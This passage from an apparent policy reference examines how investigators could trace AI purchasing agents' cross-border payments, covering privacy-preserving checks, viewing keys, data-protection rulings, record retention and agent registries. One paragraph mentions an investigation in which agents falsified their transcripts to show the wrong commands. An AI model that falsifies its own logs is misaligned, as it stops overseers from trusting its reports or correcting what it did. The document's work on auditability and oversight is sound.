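The other test, a South Korean company's purchase of an Australian company's debt securities, ran in Swift's experimental environment with two test banks. The software gave each set of proofs an identifier and included it in the payment message. This may be the most useful feature for supervisors, because it lets them match a payment to the checks behind it. Central banks could also look up individual checks, including the names of both parties, so the design hides data mainly from other banks.

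Mandala handled only rules that can be expressed as a number or a list. It left out checks on who owns a company, so the sanctioned buyer's new shell company would have passed. BIS says it needs more analysis to show whether the system would save money. In November 2025, it announced a second phase to measure the benefits, with India, Kuwait and the Philippines among the new partners (BIS's *Project Mandala*). It doesn't appear to have published results from that phase yet.

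### Swift's trials and the banks that share openly

In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced the results of trials with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ and BNY. In one trial, the banks trained a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. Only what the model learned went to a central server that Swift managed, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*. The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data.

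This is a fairer comparison than Aurora's main one, because both sides used machine learning. But the announcement doesn't give the detection rates or the number of false alarms. "Twice as effective" could mean an increase from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and a bank would judge these very differently.

In the other trial, banks checked suspicious accounts with each other in real time. This trial also used artificial data in a test environment, according to a companion article from Swift (2025). Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

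Some banks within a single country have started to share real data more directly. *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that five Singapore banks have begun pooling transactions so that AI can look for scams, and that the country's central bank plans to start studying a shared detection system in 2027. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crime bureau has clarified what banks can share to stop scams, and that a banking group welcomed this but wants Congress to write the legal protection into law. Domestic sharing is easier partly because the banks have the same regulators and privacy law. Cross-border sharing has a greater need for the privacy techniques, but it also faces blocking and localisation laws.

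### Keys that open one account

Some payment systems hide transactions from the public but let the holder of a key read them. On Zcash, a blockchain that can encrypt payments, an account's owner can create a "viewing key" that reveals the account's history but can't be used to spend its money. One key can cover many addresses, which would suit an AI agent that uses a new address for each purchase.

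If the German manufacturer had used such an account, the account's viewing key could show the US authority the payment for the components and perhaps a later payment from the sanctioned buyer. But it would also reveal payments to every other supplier. The owner can't cancel a viewing key after handing it over, so the authority could keep watching the account after its inquiry ended. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to move its money to an account with a new key.

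The main dispute is over who should hold the key. If only the manufacturer has it, the manufacturer can refuse to hand it over, claim to have lost it, or give up the key to a clean account and conceal another. If the company that issues the tokens has a master key, investigators can act without the manufacturer's help, but anyone who steals that key can read everyone's payments. Any government with power over the issuer could also demand the master key.

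One compromise is to split the key, as the US government proposed in 1993 with the Clipper chip for encrypted phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. Few people wanted a phone that the government could unlock, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to block the government's access.

If a key were split between Germany, Singapore and the United States, and any two could open an account, Germany and the United States could open a Singapore company's account over Singapore's objection. If all three had to agree, any one could block the request, and the arrangement would be little better than asking for the record.

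### Questions the investigator hasn't thought of yet

Somebody has to choose a question before using any of these tools. In the component purchase, Mandala's sanctions check would correctly find that the supplier was not on a sanctions list. The useful question is whether the delivery address changed during the negotiation, but an investigator might think of it only after reading the log.

Detection models can find patterns that nobody has described, but the best models in Aurora learned from labelled examples of laundering, so they would be less reliable with a new kind of scheme. BIS also points out that investigators of trade-based laundering may need invoices and shipping records, which payment data don't include.

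In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR discovered the falsified entries only after OpenAI gave it a much fuller set of transcripts. If METR could have asked only yes-or-no questions, it might never have thought to ask whether agents had made their transcripts show the wrong commands.

Supporters can reasonably reply that these tools can show an investigator which log to request, so they don't have to replace the log. Suppose the US authority knows of 12 warehouses that the sanctioned buyer uses. It could run an encrypted match between their addresses and the delivery addresses in exporters' logs. If Warehouse B appeared in one entry of the German manufacturer's log, the authority could formally request the record of the negotiation around that entry.

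This seems to be the most promising use, but it requires exporters to have kept their logs and to write addresses in the same way. It also conflicts with oversight. Encryption could hide the 12 addresses from the exporters to avoid warning the buyer, but if it also hid them from German officials, nobody could check whether the search was justified. The overseers of the terrorist finance program can block searches because they can read them. A German authority would also need to see the searches, even if the exporters didn't.

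### Are coded data still personal data?

Under EU law, data are personal if they relate to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Data with names replaced by codes normally remain personal for a company that keeps the key. BIS warned in 2023 that data encrypted as in Aurora might count as coded rather than anonymous, because someone with the key could still identify the customer.

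In September 2025, the EU's highest court partly clarified when coded data count as personal data. The EU's bank resolution authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names. The court held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for every recipient, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But the authority could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them in advance who might receive their data.

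The ruling suggests that, in encrypted matching, a German bank would have to treat its scrambled customer list as personal data, while a Singapore bank that couldn't decode the list might not. That would make sharing somewhat easier, but it wouldn't settle what happens after a match, when the purpose is usually to identify the customer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into data protection law.

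### Who answers for a wrong match?

Suppose the German bank checks a payment against last week's sanctions list and sends the Singapore bank a valid proof. The Singapore bank skips its own check and releases the money to someone the United States added to the list yesterday. Anyone who checked the hash in the proof could tell that the list was old. BIS left open who would be liable when one bank relies on another's check, or when a bank or central bank supplies an outdated rule.

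A bank might therefore repeat every check to protect itself, which would remove much of the saving that Mandala is supposed to bring. Regulators could prevent this by promising not to punish a bank that relied on a valid and recent proof, but then banks would have less reason to look for mistakes.

False matches harm customers, who may find their payments blocked without knowing why. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could itself count as a decision about a person if lenders relied heavily on it. A shared fraud score might fall under the same rule. If a model trained by 13 banks gave a customer a wrong score, the customer would have trouble finding out which bank's data had caused the error, because no bank could see the others' records.

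## Tracing one transaction record by record

A privacy-preserving query works only if somebody kept the record and an investigator can find it. In October, the US authority knows the German manufacturer's name and suspects that the components it bought in March reached a sanctioned buyer. To learn how, the authority has to connect six records. Suppose the companies behaved as most companies probably do today. The banks kept their usual files and the manufacturer gave its agent written limits, but nobody agreed on shared identifiers or planned for an investigation.

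### The bank transfer

The authority starts with the US correspondent bank, which it can subpoena directly. The bank's staff search March's payments for the manufacturer's name and find a $48,000 payment to the Singapore supplier, listed with invoice number 7731 and a tracking reference (UETR). They could have missed it if a payment company had sent the money in its own name.

The tracking reference and the account numbers lead to customer files at the German and Singapore banks. US authorities can demand those files, though a dispute over local secrecy law could take months. The files contain the companies' official names and numbers, which the authority can look up in public company registers or, if the companies have LEIs, in GLEIF's database. The authority now knows who paid whom but knows nothing about the delivery address.

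The mandate is harder to find because the payment message doesn't refer to it. The authority has to ask the manufacturer, or German officials, for the limits that applied in March to whichever agent ordered the goods on invoice 7731, and the manufacturer may have overwritten those limits.

The purchasing agent's log is on a US cloud company's servers. Prosecutors who suspected a crime could get a readable copy with a warrant, unless the manufacturer had encrypted the log. But a sanctions office seeking a civil fine would need the manufacturer's cooperation or Germany's help. Once investigators have the log, they can find the purchase in seconds if the agent recorded the invoice number. Otherwise they have to search by amount and date.

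The supplier keeps the other copy of the negotiation in Singapore. The two logs probably use different session codes, but investigators can match the messages word for word if both companies kept the full text. If each company kept only hashes and computed them differently, the messages can't be matched.

If all six links are intact, the authority might see that the sales agent proposed Warehouse B and that the purchasing agent accepted it without asking anyone. The authority would then investigate the supplier and whoever rents the warehouse.

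### The stablecoin payment

If the payment was made in stablecoins, the authority can read it on the blockchain without anyone's permission, but it can't search by name. It could look for transfers of exactly 48,000 tokens in March and might find hundreds. More realistically, it would ask exchanges whether the manufacturer was a customer and which addresses it used. If both companies used self-held wallets, no exchange would know, and the authority would first have to obtain the agent's log and use it to find the payment.

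The log is easier to match to a stablecoin payment than to a bank transfer. The agent's software submitted the stablecoin payment itself, so it probably recorded the blockchain's transaction identifier. A bank's tracking reference is in the log only if somebody added it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell, finds that payment protocols such as x402 leave some audit trail but not enough for full regulatory compliance. It also warns that criminals could pass money through chains of agents to hide who ultimately owns it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that supervisors need records that link a natural-language instruction to its technical execution and to somebody legally accountable. In this purchase, the blockchain records only part of the execution.

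### After seven months

The delay hardly affects the financial records. Banks in all three countries generally have to keep payment and customer records for at least five years, and the blockchain entry is permanent.

The logs are much more vulnerable. The agent paid on 12 March, so a manufacturer that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted this one on 12 September, a month before the inquiry began. The log might not last even six months, because the EU's minimum retention period probably won't apply to a purchasing agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that the minimum may not apply directly even to trading agents. US brokers must store electronic records so that any change leaves a trace, but this rule covers the firm's books and not an agent's internal steps.

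Germany's rule on commercial letters might still save the offers and acceptances, though not the agent's internal steps.

Legal requests add to the delay. If Germany took ten months to answer one, as the United States once did on average, the log would have to be kept for seventeen months. A US agency can order a cloud company to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, but by October the records may already have been deleted.

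| Link | Record and holder | Join key | Route for the US authority | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (bank) | Payment message, US correspondent bank | Payer's name, then invoice number and UETR | Subpoena | A payment company's name hides the manufacturer's |
| Payment (stablecoin) | Blockchain entry, public | Address or transaction identifier | None needed | The authority has a name but no address |
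| Account holders (bank) | Customer files, German and Singapore banks | Account number, UETR | Demand backed by the banks' US accounts, or a request abroad | Dispute over secrecy law |
| Account holders (stablecoin) | Customer files, exchanges | Address | Subpoena in the US, request elsewhere | Both companies used self-held wallets |
| Legal entities | Company registers, LEI database | Company number or LEI | Public | A shell company hides its owner |
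| Mandate | Manufacturer, Germany | Invoice number at best | Voluntary disclosure or request to Germany | The company overwrote the March limits |
| Purchasing agent's log | Manufacturer, on US cloud servers | Invoice number or blockchain identifier; otherwise amount and date | Warrant to the cloud company, or request to Germany | The company deleted it within six months |
| Exchange between the agents | Supplier, Singapore | Text of the messages | Request to Singapore | The company deleted it or kept only hashes |

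### Six links at 95%

Suppose each of the six links works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So about one reconstruction in four would fail, even though each link looks reliable by itself. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would need to work about 99.1% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

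In practice, a single event can make several records unavailable. If the manufacturer wipes one server, the authority may lose both the mandate and the log. If Singapore refuses to help, the authority loses the supplier's log and perhaps the supplier's bank file.

This doesn't necessarily lower the average success rate. Imagine 100 purchases, of which 95 leave all six records and five leave none. Each link still works 95% of the time, and so does the whole chain. But the five are likely to be purchases where somebody had something to hide, and those are the ones a sanctions office investigates. A high success rate across ordinary purchases would be weak evidence that the records would exist for the purchases under investigation.

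### A central database of agent transactions

Supporters of a central database could argue that it would replace six inquiries with one search. Companies would report each offer, acceptance and payment as it happened, so they couldn't delete the evidence later. Supervisors could also notice problems that no company had reported, such as forty firms' agents accepting changed addresses in the same week. The CAT already links trillions of events a year at a low cost per event.

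No published proposal seems to go quite this far. The closest academic one may be *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025), which proposes that financial regulators run software that collects anonymised data from many institutions and looks for crimes involving several parties. But it would leave much of the oversight inside firms, partly out of concern that attackers could take over a centralised system. Anonymised data also wouldn't identify the manufacturer.

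China is building a system of identity codes for agents that could support such a database. In June 2026 its standards agency released seven guidance documents on connecting agents, which include the code system, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The agency plans to make the codes mandatory after trials and to develop standards for auditing agents and for trading between them. Mandatory codes would remove one of the main obstacles to recording agents' transactions, although a register of agents doesn't itself record them.

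### Local logs with shared identifiers

Under this design, each company keeps its own log in a common format, and an authority that needs a log requests it from its counterpart in the country where it is kept. Supporters can point out that business secrets stay with the company and that no state has to give foreign officials direct access to the logs. Securities regulators already exchange information this way. Nguyen and Husain have tested agent identities that need no central authority.

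Much of the academic work on agent identifiers and registries fits this design. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because an investigator may otherwise not know whom to investigate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that businesses could refuse to deal with agents that lack one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the missing identification system to birth registration, which people need before they can use courts and other institutions. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) makes a similar case for registering agents. The registries compared in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) are instead meant mainly to help agents find each other and check what other agents can do.

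#### Voluntary or compulsory registration

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier, the standard level adds legal protections, and the full level requires a financial bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. Werbach expects the protections and the resulting insurance market to attract companies without a government mandate.

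Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think in *How to Count AIs* that voluntary registration will fall short because some agents will lie and some businesses that deal with them will prefer not to know. They would require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. This seems right for sanctions cases, because a supplier that suspects its customer of reselling to a sanctioned buyer has a good reason not to ask.

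A bill in the US Senate would also require providers of consumers' agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time auditable records, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill focuses on consumer uses such as online shopping, so it probably wouldn't cover the German manufacturer's agent.

#### What a registry would hold

Arbel and colleagues would tie each agent to a new kind of company that AI systems run and people own. A public registry would list each company's keys and its agents' spending limits, and countries would recognise each other's registrations, as they do for ordinary companies. The Singapore supplier could check almost instantly that the purchasing agent was allowed to spend $48,000. But it could also see that the limit was $50,000 and raise its price.

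Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private design from a workshop in August. Each agent would have a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate, and a third-party registry would record which person or company was behind it. A neutral party could hold sensitive details and release them only through legal process. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means an agent uses a different one with each counterparty. This protects privacy well, but the supplier and the bank would have different identifiers for the same agent, and investigators would need the registry to match them.

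*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent when it is created, because later registration leaves no record of who authorised its earlier acts. The registry would be independent of AI companies and wouldn't need to hold the contents of deals. They note that the EU's existing database covers only certain high-risk systems and probably misses most agents.

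In the bank variant, a registry would add little, because the bank records already identify both companies. It would help much more if the companies paid from self-held wallets. Either way, the authority would need the logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November 2025 update that it was too early to tell whether such schemes can work at scale.

### Existing financial records plus signed mandates

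Supporters of this design see no need for a new trail because banks already identify their customers, keep records for years and answer to supervisors. In their view, the main thing missing is proof of what the agent was allowed to do. The Payments Association, an industry group, has published the argument that agents need controlled delegation over payment systems, most of which already exist. Open Banker argues for updating current regulation to include signed mandates and agent identities. The IMF note on agents' payments separates deciding what to buy from authorising and settling the payment, partly to show where fixed rules remain essential. With that separation, a supervisor could examine the authorisation even if the agent's reasons for choosing a supplier were unclear.

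According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026), Singapore's central bank doesn't want an agent to move money until a bank has confirmed which agent it is, what it may do and how much risk it may take. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

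For the component purchase, the authority would get records of the payment, the account holders and the companies, along with a mandate showing that $48,000 was within the limit. These records would probably rule out an impostor, but they wouldn't show who proposed Warehouse B. If the companies used self-held wallets, no bank would have checked the mandate.

### The same purchase under each design

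The entries below are estimates, because nobody yet runs either a central database or a common log system for agents' purchases.

| | Central database | Local logs, shared identifiers | Financial records plus mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Weeks to months, for requests to Germany and Singapore | Days for the US bank's records, longer for foreign files |
| Completeness | All six records, if companies report their messages | All six, if both companies kept their logs | Four of the six |
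| Cost | Highest: a new system, and reporting by every company | Moderate: new software and longer storage at each company | Lowest: mostly issuing and checking mandates |
| Exposure to breaches | One theft could reveal many companies' prices and suppliers | Usually one company at a time, but a registry would attract attackers | Little beyond what banks already hold |
| Consent from states | Shared access to the database, or linked national databases | A common format and agreements to answer requests | Little that is new, apart from recognising foreign mandates |

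The need for state consent is the biggest obstacle to a central database. Derivatives databases are still separate, even though they had the G20's support and covered a small group of regulated firms. Kurtz and Krawiecka call some conflicts between EU, US and Chinese rules for AI irreconcilable.

Local logs fit this purchase best because they are the cheapest way to preserve the negotiation. A common format would move the two agents from what Reid and colleagues call an "open environment", which has no central authority, towards "federated governance" under agreed rules, but that would take years. Signed mandates could spread sooner and would work well alongside the logs, since banks could supply the first four records and the companies the other two.

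### A minimum set of shared fields

The following set of fields is this reference's inference from the trace, not a published proposal. It assumes each log already records times. Both companies would store every field except the payment reference with each message their agents exchange, and would add the payment reference when the money moves.

| Field | Example | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
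| Deal identifier | The supplier's LEI and a quote number, repeated on the invoice | Different session codes in the two logs |
| Company identifiers | LEI, or country and company number, for the principal and for the deployer if different | Uncertainty about who was responsible and who has the log |
| Mandate hash | Fingerprint of the limits in force | Overwritten limits |
| Message hash | Fingerprint of the text, with random data added to prevent guessing | No proof that the text is unchanged |
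| Hash of the message it answers | Fingerprint of the previous offer | Uncertain order of events |
| Payment reference | UETR or blockchain transaction identifier | No exact link between the log and the money |

A short list is easier for companies and governments to agree on. Nguyen and Husain applied a similar test to their agents' certificates, which contain only the six fields their checks read. Recording the fields with each message follows *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which concludes from credit decisions that messages between agents should be the main unit of audit evidence. A supervisor looking for a fault across many companies would also want the model's name and version, but investigators could reconstruct this purchase without them.

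With these fields, the US authority would take the UETR from the correspondent bank and ask Germany for the log entries that contain it. Those entries would give the deal identifier and the hash of the offer that the purchasing agent accepted. The authority could then ask Singapore for that specific message. Banks wouldn't have to change their payment messages, because the companies would copy the payment reference into their own logs.

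The fields would be useless if the companies deleted the text they refer to. Keeping the agents' messages and mandates for five years, as banks keep payment records, would cover most investigations, but would also mean storing more personal data about employees. If the two companies colluded, they could still leave Warehouse B out of both logs, and the shipping papers might then be the best evidence left.
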